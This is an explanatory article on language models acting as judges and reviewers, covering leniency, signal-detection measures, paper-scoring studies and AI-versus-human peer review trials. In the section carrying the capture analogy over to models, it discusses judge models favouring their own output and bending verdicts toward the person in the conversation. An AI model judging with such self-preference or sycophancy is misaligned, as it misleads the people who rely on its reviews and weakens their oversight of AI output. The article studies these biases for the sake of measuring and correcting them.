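# Leniency and deference when language models review others' work

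## What separates a diligent reviewer from a captured one?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that replies in writing to the text it receives. Developers built these models to write answers, prose and code, and since about 2023 they have also used them to check what people and other models have written. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define this use broadly, as a model evaluating objects, actions or decisions by rules, criteria or preferences set beforehand.

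A human reviewer can fail by missing faults or by going easy on particular people. Scholars of government have studied this favouritism in regulators for half a century and call it capture. Their work offers a way to ask whether a model that passes bad work is unskilled, generally lenient, or partial to someone.

### The jobs

Some review work is grading, and a model that does it is called a *model judge*. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to a question or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, describes both formats and a variant in which the model also sees a reference solution. The study found that GPT-4, a leading model of the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often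 as humans agreed with one another. The result was attractive because human ratings are slow and expensive. But agreement with people is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because people and models may share a bias, such as preferring long answers even when they are worse.

Other models review code. Programmers who share a code base submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before the change is merged. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, now lets a model approve pull requests from the library's own maintainers. Meta's in-house system, RADAR, automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a model's review. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic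 has launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests.

It is hard to say how widely organisations rely on AI code review, but the available figures are large. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In it, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote, and only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing such code. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports figures from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers who followed a single mid-size company. Automated AI reviews there rose from around 19% to around 84%, while the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%.

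Models also review scientific papers. Gu and colleagues mention this as a possible response to the sharp growth in submissions. A *model reviewer* is a model that writes a review of a piece of work, with or without a score.

### Counting a reviewer's errors

Suppose a trusted standard, such as an answer key or thorough software tests, has sorted 100 pieces of work into 50 sound and 50 faulty. A reviewer passes 45 of the sound works and 40 of the faulty ones. Its *true positive rate*, the share of sound work it passes, is 90%. Its *true negative rate*, the share of faulty work it rejects, is 20%.

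A single accuracy figure can hide the difference. If 90 of 100 works are sound, a reviewer that passes everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the flawed works, so its true negative rate is zero. In a small, older test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, a true negative rate of 30%. When they gave it a reference solution, the number of failures fell to 3.

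*Leniency* means passing or scoring work above what the trusted standard would give it. It differs from a lack of *discrimination*, which is how well a reviewer's verdicts separate good work from bad, whatever its general strictness. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a rough gauge is

discrimination = share of sound work passed − share of faulty work passed.

The reviewer above scores 10 points (90 − 80). A harsher one that passes 60% of the sound work and 10% of the faulty work scores 50. A reviewer that passes everything scores zero, as does one that rejects everything.

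Two examiners can differ in severity yet rank work identically. If one gives three essays 9, 8 and 7 and the other gives them 4, 3 and 2, then with a pass mark of 5 the first passes all three and the second passes none. Someone who knows the examiners' habits can correct for this by moving the pass mark, but that doesn't help when an examiner's scores are unrelated to quality.

### What capture means

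Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under and shape it mainly for their own benefit. In one of his examples, from the early 1930s, trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. The same truck with the same load would damage a road equally in either case, so the limits differed according to the harm to the railways.

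Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers came to identify it with the idea. Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more exactly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* as the result or process by which regulation, in law or application, consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

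They ask three things of anyone who alleges it:

- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Accusers most often skip the last demand. A rule can benefit a firm by mistake or by coincidence, and Stigler's practice of inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits cannot distinguish these cases from capture. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) adds other innocent explanations, such as that the industry and the public sometimes want the same thing, or that the agency is rationally weighing some other feature of the firms.

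Capture also varies in degree and direction. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing it. Stigler worried about regulators who kept newcomers out, and noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think the more typical worry of recent decades has been "corrosive" capture, in which rules and enforcement become laxer than lawmakers intended. Leniency in a reviewer resembles corrosive capture.

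Bribery is the obvious mechanism, although writers disagree about whether it counts as capture. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribery and promises of later jobs as corruption instead. The mechanism that matters most for models involves no payment. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggests that American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crash of 2007–2009 because many of them sincerely believed what the banks told them. He calls this process *cultural capture*, because it works through shared understandings that nobody states, and he identifies three channels for it.

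**Identity.** Regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group. Kwak describes a visit by a team from the new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to a man from the bank's regular regulator, mistaking him for a member of the team, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

**Status.** People also favour those of higher status, even when that status is irrelevant. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants offered more money in a bargaining game to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random.

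Reviewers also lean toward people they know and will meet again. A blogger who attended a friendly briefing at the US Treasury reported that he left more sympathetic to the officials and so had been corrupted "a little", though the only material benefit was cookies.

Kwak expects these pressures to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to examine it, because people who cannot judge a question on its merits rely on such signals instead.

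The theory's weak point is that cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak admitted that the hard part was distinguishing it from plain ideology, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he fully conceded the problem of identification. Carpenter and Moss accept that a culturally captured agency may not be fully aware that it is captured, but they still want evidence that the industry set out to capture it.

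### What diligence means

A diligent reviewer holds all comers to one standard. It makes a real search for faults. And its verdicts move only for evidence.

The search is easy to neglect because a careless review can look like a careful one. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary math problem, even though it could solve the problem when asked separately. It did not use that ability when grading. Reading an answer and finding it plausible is different from working the problem and comparing results.

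A diligent reviewer changes a verdict only for evidence, such as an author pointing to a step in the proof that the reviewer overlooked. Refusing to change it then would be stubborn, but an author who merely repeats the original claim with more feeling has given no reason to change it. Reputation is a harder case. Kwak grants that academic endorsement may be a valid proxy for a theory's correctness, and a busy reader who cannot check a result may reasonably give weight to its author's record. Relying on reputation is less excusable when the work is easier to check, and checking it is the reviewer's job.

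### Two reviewers

Suppose that 20 faulty works arrive, 10 from strangers to the reviewer and 10 from allies.

| | Passes, strangers' work | Passes, allies' work | Total passed | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer X | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Reviewer Y | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 50% |

X and Y catch the same number of faulty works, but only Y looks captured. Y catches 80% of the strangers' faulty works, so it can find faults, but it catches only 20% of the allies'. X may be unskilled or lazy, but it treats strangers and allies alike. X still isn't diligent, because it misses half of the faulty works. A reviewer that passed all 20 would be more lenient than either and would also show no gap between strangers and allies.

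The table shows only that Y looks captured. If Y's ten passes had fallen at random among the 20 works, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about twice in a hundred times. A bigger concern is that the allies' faults may have been harder to spot. Showing the reviewer the same work under different names would address this. It would also help to include some sound work, since a captured reviewer may reject good submissions from strangers as well as pass bad ones from allies, much as the regulators Stigler described kept out new airlines.

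The table cannot detect a regulator that is soft on every firm in its industry. Comparing its treatment of one firm with another won't reveal the leniency, because it favors them all. The comparison has to be with an outside standard, or with the same reviewer's verdict when the interested party is absent.

### Carrying the scheme over to models

Kwak's three channels suggest what to look for in a model:

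- Identity would appear as favour to the model's own kind, meaning its own output (self-preference) or that of related models.
- Status would appear as higher marks for the same work under an eminent name.
- Relationship would appear as a verdict that bends toward the person in the conversation, which researchers call sycophancy.

For each, the test is to hold the work fixed and vary the circumstance.

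The term *capture* applies to language models by analogy. A model has no social ties to the party under review and no future job to consider, but it can show the same pattern without having any interest of its own. If training has left it with a tendency to score familiar phrasing highly, or to agree with whoever is writing to it, its verdicts will depend on the party under review, just as a partial official's would. Applied to a model, *capture* therefore means leniency that depends on the identity, standing or wishes of the party under review. This is looser than the definition of Carpenter and Moss, who would also require the favoured party to have brought the leniency about. A judge model that overrates its own developer's models would serve that developer's interest, but we can't tell from its scores whether the developer intended this.

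Controlled experiments are easier to run on models than on regulators. Kwak observes that laboratory experiments can isolate one motive from another, but that this is unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. A researcher can't have an agency decide the same case again with no memory of the first hearing and a different bank's name on the file, but can have a model do this thousands of times. The requirement for an account of the public interest is also easier to meet when the work under review has an answer key. It remains hard to meet for scientific papers, where the trusted standard is usually the opinion of other reviewers.

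Position bias, a well-known flaw, falls outside the scheme. Zheng and colleagues used the term for the way some judges change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first will pick a stranger's answer in one order and an ally's in the other. This makes the judge unreliable and lowers its discrimination between good and bad work, but it does not show favouritism toward either author.

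## Do model reviewers pass work that should fail?

In one large test, most model reviewers passed work that should have failed. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge written comments on faulty programs. High-school students had written the 366 programs for 69 Python assignments. One assignment asked for code that swaps the values of two variables, x and y. A student who writes "x, y = x, y" has changed nothing, and a useful comment would correct the right-hand side to "y, x".

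Each of the 14 models commented on every program, then classed all the models' comments as valid or invalid. In the judging prompt, the comments were presented as a teaching assistant's work, with a warning that some might be invalid. The models were instructed to identify the student's mistakes before assessing the comments. Human experts labelled the comments of six models, and five of those models' comments took about 200 hours to label. The experts found about 7.5% of the comments invalid. Most of the invalid comments made a wrong suggestion, and about a fifth referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

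Most of the 14 judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this combination of a high true positive rate and a low true negative rate *agreeableness bias*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest rate of any judge, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest rate.

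Earlier studies had similar findings. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 had a true negative rate of 30% on mathematics, and *Judging the Judges* (Thakur and colleagues, 2024) reported a positive bias in model judges. The later study measured the two rates separately for many judges. It did not test human teachers on the same task, so nobody knows how many of the invalid comments a busy teacher would have accepted.

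### How rare faults hide leniency

These judges would score well on accuracy, a conventional measure. A judge that correctly classes 96% of the comments that should pass and 25% of those that should fail is right about 91% of the time (0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 25%). But a judge that passed every comment unread would score 92.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 81.5%, so a developer choosing among these three by accuracy would pick the one that catches no bad comments.

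*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) used a judge to check 105 responses from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for faithful description. The judge called every response faithful, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 (97%) but missed all three inaccuracies they had found. Three faults are too few to estimate its true negative rate, since a judge that catches half of all faults would miss three in a row one time in eight. The researchers considered other measures besides raw agreement and decided to keep the judge.

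The damage becomes visible when good work is less common. Let g be the true share of valid work, and write TPR and TNR for the judge's true positive and true negative rates. The share of work that the judge passes is then

reported pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

The first term is the valid work that the judge passes, and the second is the invalid work that it passes. If half the work is valid, a judge that passes 96% of valid work and rejects 25% of invalid work has an overall pass rate of 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 75% = 85.5%. The table applies the formula to that judge and to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

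| True share of valid work | Reported by a judge at 96% / 25% | Reported by Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.8% / 53.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.3% | 55.8% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 65.2% |
| 75% | 90.8% | 74.5% |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | 81.0% |

In the last row, which is close to the conditions of the study, the lenient judge is off by only two points and the stricter one by more than eleven. Someone who tested both judges only on strong models would conclude that the lenient one was better. But the lenient judge would mark four in five answers correct for a model that gets only one in four right.

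The lenient judge's column also moves very little. As the true share climbs from 25% to 75%, the reported share climbs by about ten points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

reported pass rate = (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1).

The multiplier on g, which is the rough gauge of discrimination from the previous section, is 0.21 for this judge, so two models that really differ by ten points will seem to differ by about two. In principle, a developer who knows both rates can solve the equation for g, but dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the reported pass rate almost fivefold.

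### A low bar or poor discrimination?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can help distinguish a reviewer with a low standard for passing work from one that is poor at telling good work from bad.

Its standard version assumes that a judge in effect gives each item an internal score and passes whatever lies above a bar. The scores of sound items follow a bell curve. The scores of faulty items follow a second bell curve with a lower average and, by assumption, the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, goes by the name d′ ("d-prime"). It measures discrimination alone, because moving the bar leaves both curves where they are. Two rates are enough to calculate it:

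d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). For the judge at 96% and 25%, d′ is 1.75 − 0.67, or about 1.1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 0.99 − (−0.09), which is also about 1.1. On this model Gemini is stricter than the typical judge without being any sharper.

The rough gauge gives a different impression, with 21 points for the typical judge and 37 for Gemini, because it depends partly on where the judge sets its bar. With d′ fixed at 1.1, the gauge is near zero if the bar is so low that the judge passes almost everything, or so high that it passes almost nothing. The gauge peaks at about 41 points when the bar is halfway between the two averages. Gemini's bar is near that point, and the typical judge's is far below it.

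So a low bar accounts for much of the leniency, but with a d′ of 1.1, raising it would also mean rejecting many sound comments. To reject 90% of faulty comments, a judge with that d′ would have to reject nearly 60% of sound ones. Rejecting 90% of faulty comments while passing 90% of sound ones would take a d′ of about 2.6.

The calculation calls for some caution because 96% and 25% are limits that most judges lay beyond, not any one judge's results, and small changes in a rate near 100% have a large effect on d′. A judge that passed 99% of sound work and still rejected 25% of faulty work would have a d′ of about 1.7, well above Gemini's. One pair of rates per judge also cannot show whether the two curves have equal spreads. A better test would collect graded scores from a single judge and move its pass mark step by step, which is possible with scores for papers.

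### Pooling judges and correcting their totals

Asking several judges did not fully solve the problem for Jain and colleagues. A majority vote of all 14 still misestimated the share of valid comments by up to 14.8 percentage points, partly because almost 10% of the judgments were missing or in the wrong format. After the researchers repaired many of these, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

A minority veto worked better than a majority vote. If any four of the 14 judges called a comment invalid, the panel rejected it. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points on the repaired data. The panel passed 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones, compared with 19.2% under the majority vote.

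The panel still detects invalid comments poorly, with a d′ of about 1.2, hardly more than a single judge's. If 14 judges each passed 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones, and made their mistakes independently, a panel that rejected on any two votes would pass about 89% of the valid comments and catch about 90% of the invalid ones. But the real judges make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less. Even after the repairs, more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14, compared with less than 2% if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites related evidence from Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies.

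The second remedy corrects the overall pass rates without changing individual verdicts. With 14 models judging 14 models, Jain and colleagues had 196 reported pass rates. They assumed that each rate followed the formula above and looked for the 42 unknowns (a g, a TPR and a TNR for every model) that fitted best. The pass rates alone do not determine these values. For example, a rate of 94% could come from a perfect judge and a model that is right 94% of the time, or from a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% and a model that is right about 90% of the time. As a result, the method's largest error without human labels was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's comments, the method matched the veto. With labels for five models, its error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 points.

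This is a good result, but an easy test makes it look somewhat better than it is. All six labelled models were correct between 86.5% and 95.4% of the time, so guessing 91% for each would never miss by more than 4.5 points, slightly better than the repaired majority vote. That guess benefits from hindsight, but so does the veto, since the researchers used the human labels to settle on four votes. The regression also assumes that a judge's two rates stay the same whichever model it is judging, and the data come from a single task.

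The regression corrects the totals but leaves each individual verdict unchanged. Even a perfect correction would therefore help a developer choose between two models but wouldn't tell a student whether the comment on the screen is wrong.

### Scores for papers

Scientific papers have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's scores with human reviewers' scores and conference decisions. Most use data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

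Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models score 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the same versions that the human reviewers had read. The human scores averaged 4.3 and GPT-5's averaged 6.8. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, both open-weight models, each averaged 7.9.

| Reviewer | Mean score, 21 accepted papers | Mean score, 29 rejected papers | Gap |
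|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |

All three models are lenient, but the gap between their scores for accepted and rejected papers matters more than their averages. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points above the humans. Subtracting 2.5 from all its scores leaves the accepted papers at 4.8 and the rejected ones at 3.9, still in the right order and close to the human scale. Llama scored 3.6 points above the humans, and subtracting that leaves both groups at about 4.4. Subtracting a different constant or stretching the scale wouldn't separate the two groups, because there is no gap between them to begin with. Information about which papers are better would have to come from a source other than Llama's scores.

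GPT-5's gap is a little over half the human one, and GPT-5 seems to separate these papers less well than the humans do. A reviewer that uses only the scores from 6 to 8 will show small gaps even if it ranks papers perfectly, but GPT-5's gap is smaller by a similar ratio when measured against the spread of scores within each group, at about 0.9 standard deviations compared with 1.5 for the humans. GPT-5's scores have a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, compared with roughly zero for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

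The human reviewers have two advantages in this comparison. Each human figure averages nearly four reviews of a paper, which evens out individual quirks. More importantly, the conference used those reviews to make its decisions, so human scores would partly match the decisions even if both were poor guides to quality. Both may well be imperfect guides, so a model that disagrees with one committee's decisions is not always wrong. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first accepted.

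Zhu and colleagues ran a larger comparison in which GPT-5-mini scored 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They told the model to rate critically and gave it reference papers for each score, but it still averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers. Most of the gap came from weak papers. On average, the model scored ICLR papers 2.48 points higher than the humans did when the humans had given about 3.5, and 0.34 points lower when they had given 7.5.

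A four-point difference between papers in human scores corresponded to a difference of about 1.2 points in the model's scores. Some narrowing is normal, because some papers with very low human scores drew unusually severe reviewers, and any new reviewer, human or not, would tend to score those papers higher. Without a second set of human reviews for the same papers, it is hard to tell how much of the excess on weak papers is leniency and how much is this regression to the mean. Regression cannot explain the overall excess of 1.16 points, because it lowers high scores as well as raising low ones.

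Zhu and colleagues' sample included 500 rejected ICLR papers. They set a pass mark of 5.0, the human score that at least 95% of papers accepted as posters (the ordinary grade of acceptance) had reached. GPT-5-mini scored 479 of the 500 rejected papers at or above that mark, a true negative rate of about 4%. But the pass mark was low. ICLR reviewers that year could give 3 or 5 but not 4, so the model could fail a paper only by scoring it 3 or lower, while an average of several human scores could easily be 4.5. Some of the rejected papers presumably reached 5.0 on their human scores too. The model was lenient, but the 96% pass rate overstates how many bad papers would get through if its scores were used sensibly.

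The choice of pass mark matters a great deal. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, gave GPT-5.4 a one-paragraph prompt and had it score 100 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them rejected, from 0 to 100. Georgantas measured how well the scores separated accepted from rejected papers without setting a pass mark, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The short prompt reached 0.80. AIPR, a commercial system that runs the same model with a long rubric and a second checking pass, reached 0.87, though the difference could be due to chance.

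With the pass mark at 60, AIPR nevertheless passed almost every paper. The average of its true positive and true negative rates was 51%, where passing everything would give 50%. The short prompt, which had a lower AUROC, reached 72% at the same mark. AIPR's scores cluster near the top of the range, so 60 was too low. The 15 papers in its bottom group all scored 70 or less, and the conference had rejected them all. Georgantas owns AIPR and stands to gain from good results, but publicly fixed the analysis plan before matching scores to decisions, and the result for the short prompt does not depend on the product.

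The Python study could not make this test. Here the bar was clearly a larger problem than discrimination, though discrimination was still far from perfect. On the equal-spread model, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, close to the figure for the judges of student feedback, but the two tasks differ too much for the match to mean much. Georgantas attributes the worst errors, weak papers with high scores, partly to faults that the system could not detect because it cannot rerun an experiment or rederive a proof.

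### Reviewers that are too harsh

Some models released in 2026 are harsher than human reviewers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most of the models gave higher ratings than the human reviewers did, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher, depending on the conference. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged about half a point below the humans at both ICLR conferences, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini averaged below them at all three conferences.

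The two models differ most at the top of the scale. Llama gave 97% of the ICLR 2025 papers a score of 8 or more, while GPT-5.4-mini gave none of them a score that high. The researchers had balanced the sample across four decision categories, so roughly a quarter of the papers were "orals", the small group that the conference picks for talks. At a cutoff of 8, GPT-5.4-mini is too strict to identify excellent papers, much as Llama is too lenient to identify bad ones.

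A low average doesn't always mean that a reviewer is severe across the board. Three quarters of that ICLR sample were accepted papers, many of them outstanding, and a model that keeps to the middle of the scale will look harsh on such a sample and generous on a weaker one. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, provide a way to check, because they compared scores within each grade. They took 100 rejected papers, 100 posters and 100 orals from ICLR 2026, matched by topic, and allowed the models only even scores. These were the median scores:

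| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average per paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were harsher than the human reviewers only on orals, and did not differ reliably from them on posters or rejected papers. Part of this gap is probably regression to the mean, as with the weak papers in the GPT-5-mini study, because papers usually become orals after receiving unusually favorable reviews. None of the three models distinguished orals from posters. The paper's test statistics do not fit samples of this size, so its medians are safer evidence than its significance levels.

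Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient throughout, with medians exactly two points above those of the other two models. Medians on such a coarse scale hide a lot, and Gemini gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, while neither of the other models gave any rejected paper that score. Still, most of its leniency looks correctable. The table is also evidence against the ideas that leniency is a fixed trait of language models and that newer models no longer have it. Three leading models of about the same date read the same papers under the same instructions, and two of them were about as strict as people on ordinary submissions.

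The same model's strictness can also vary with how it is used. GPT-5.4 was slightly harsh in Li and colleagues' study and about right in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's, but inside AIPR it scored almost every paper above 60 out of 100. The scale and the instructions partly determine how strict a reviewer is, so a developer has to measure strictness in the setup people will use.

Models can be harsh outside science too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites Kundu and Barbosa (2024), who found that models gave essays lower scores than human graders did, and Mathew and colleagues (2026), who found that models took off marks for minor errors that people overlooked. Absolute error, a common measure, doesn't show whether a reviewer is harsh or lenient, because it counts a score three points too low the same as one three points too high. In *MMReview*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025)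 had 21 models score papers from a range of disciplines on a ten-point scale. When the models gave a score directly, their average absolute error against the human scores was about 2 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.1 to 4.6 for the others.

How much harm a strict judge does depends on how common good work is. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge of student feedback, reviewed 1,000 comments, of which 75 were invalid. At its measured rates, it would catch about 40 of the invalid comments but also reject about 150 valid ones, so nearly four of every five rejections would be mistakes. The typical lenient judge would catch about 19 and wrongly reject 37. A teacher who wanted to keep bad advice away from students might accept Gemini's false alarms, especially if a person looked at each rejected comment. If the system deleted whatever the judge rejected, replacing the lenient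 judge with Gemini would make students lose about five good comments for every additional bad one removed, which is worthwhile only if bad advice hurts students much more than good advice helps them.

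## Do model reviewers find real faults?

Besides a score, a review contains written criticism, from which the author learns what to fix and the editor learns what is wrong with the paper. A reviewer who gives inflated scores may still search hard for faults, and several tests from 2026 suggest that the best models now find them at least as well as human experts do.

### Models against paid experts

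*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service run by the researchers' own institute. The service pays outside academics to comment on draft papers before the authors send them to a journal. The study used 124 papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten papers had two). These human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

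Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under the same written guidelines. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the human and Claude reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred Claude's every time. Three former journal editors, who did not know that a model had written any of the reviews, chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments. Claude also had the higher average rating in all seven areas assessed, which Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* lists as sources, weaknesses, methods, theory, framing, communication, and figures and tables. Claude's reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

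To reduce the risk that a model judge would favor model prose, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different developer than the reviewer's. They also rewrote the human reviews in the model's style and reran the comparison, and separately compared only reviews of similar length. The model's reviews kept their advantage both times. Fluent but generic reviews might still have been preferred for their polish, so the researchers checked each review's claims against the manuscript.

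The editors provide the best check on the model judge, but their 30 judgments covered only ten randomly selected pairs. If each editor judged all ten, the four votes against the model's review could have formed a majority on at most two pairs, so the model's review won at least eight. If the two kinds of review were equally good, the model's would win eight or more of the ten about one time in 18.

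In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave objects that the judges never saw the papers, so they may have rewarded the form of a review over its substance. The check of claims against the manuscripts partly addresses this, and the rewriting addresses Musgrave's complaint that nobody tested for a preference for model style. But an accurate, well-written criticism can still be trivial. Musgrave argues that the best human reviewers pick out the few points that matter most, while the study's rubric rewarded comprehensiveness. That was fair to the human reviewers, because rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, but it favoured models, which are very comprehensive.

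Another critic, Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, points out that a model chose the dimensions on which the reviews competed, and that nobody compared them with dimensions people had chosen independently. The researchers did have experts look over the model's dimensions, though the experts may not have specialized in the papers' subjects. This objection applies more to the area-by-area results than to the overall ranking, which the judge made from the two reviews alone. Erz also notes that nearly all the papers were quantitative, so the result may not apply to fields such as history or ethnography.

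King told Times Higher Education that reviewers, authors and editors try not to offend one another, and that AI "takes away that sycophancy". If so, a model would be less swayed by this social pressure than a person. The experiment gives this little support, however, because rapidPeer already hides reviewers' and authors' names from each other, so its paid reviewers have less reason than most to be polite.

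King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved more after a model's review than after a human one. They also did not study what would happen if whole fields switched to model reviewers, though they worry that science would become more uniform.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite two from 2026 in which people and models reviewed the same journal manuscripts. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors who didn't know the origin of the reviews rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. These results may not conflict, because the first study compared the points that reviewers raised and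 the second collected editors' ratings. They are still a reason not to treat the Harvard result as typical, especially for models less capable than Opus 4.8.

### A trial on 22,977 papers

In a trial for its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled model review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a survey of the people who used it. The model reviews took less than a day to generate and cost less than a dollar each.

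According to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, the system used OpenAI's GPT-5. The model examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Biswas and colleagues built this procedure because earlier work had found that just asking a model for a review gave poor results. In their tests on published papers with artificial flaws, the full system found substantially more of the flaws than a simple model review did.

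Authors and committee members rated reviews on nine criteria, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Model reviews scored higher than human reviews on six. The table shows the largest differences in the model's favour and all three in the humans' favour.

| Criterion | Difference in mean rating | Better reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 | Model |
| Raising points not previously considered | 0.61 | Model |
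| Suggesting better presentation | 0.54 | Model |
| Suggesting better research design | 0.49 | Model |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 | Model |
| Not overstressing minor issues | 0.38 | Human |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 | Human |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 | Human |

Respondents thought the model found more technical errors than people did and also made more. Some of its mistakes came from misreading equations and tables. King and Worthington, by contrast, found that their model made fewer incorrect claims than people did. But they used a newer model on a different kind of paper, and they checked the claims, whereas AAAI asked people for their impressions.

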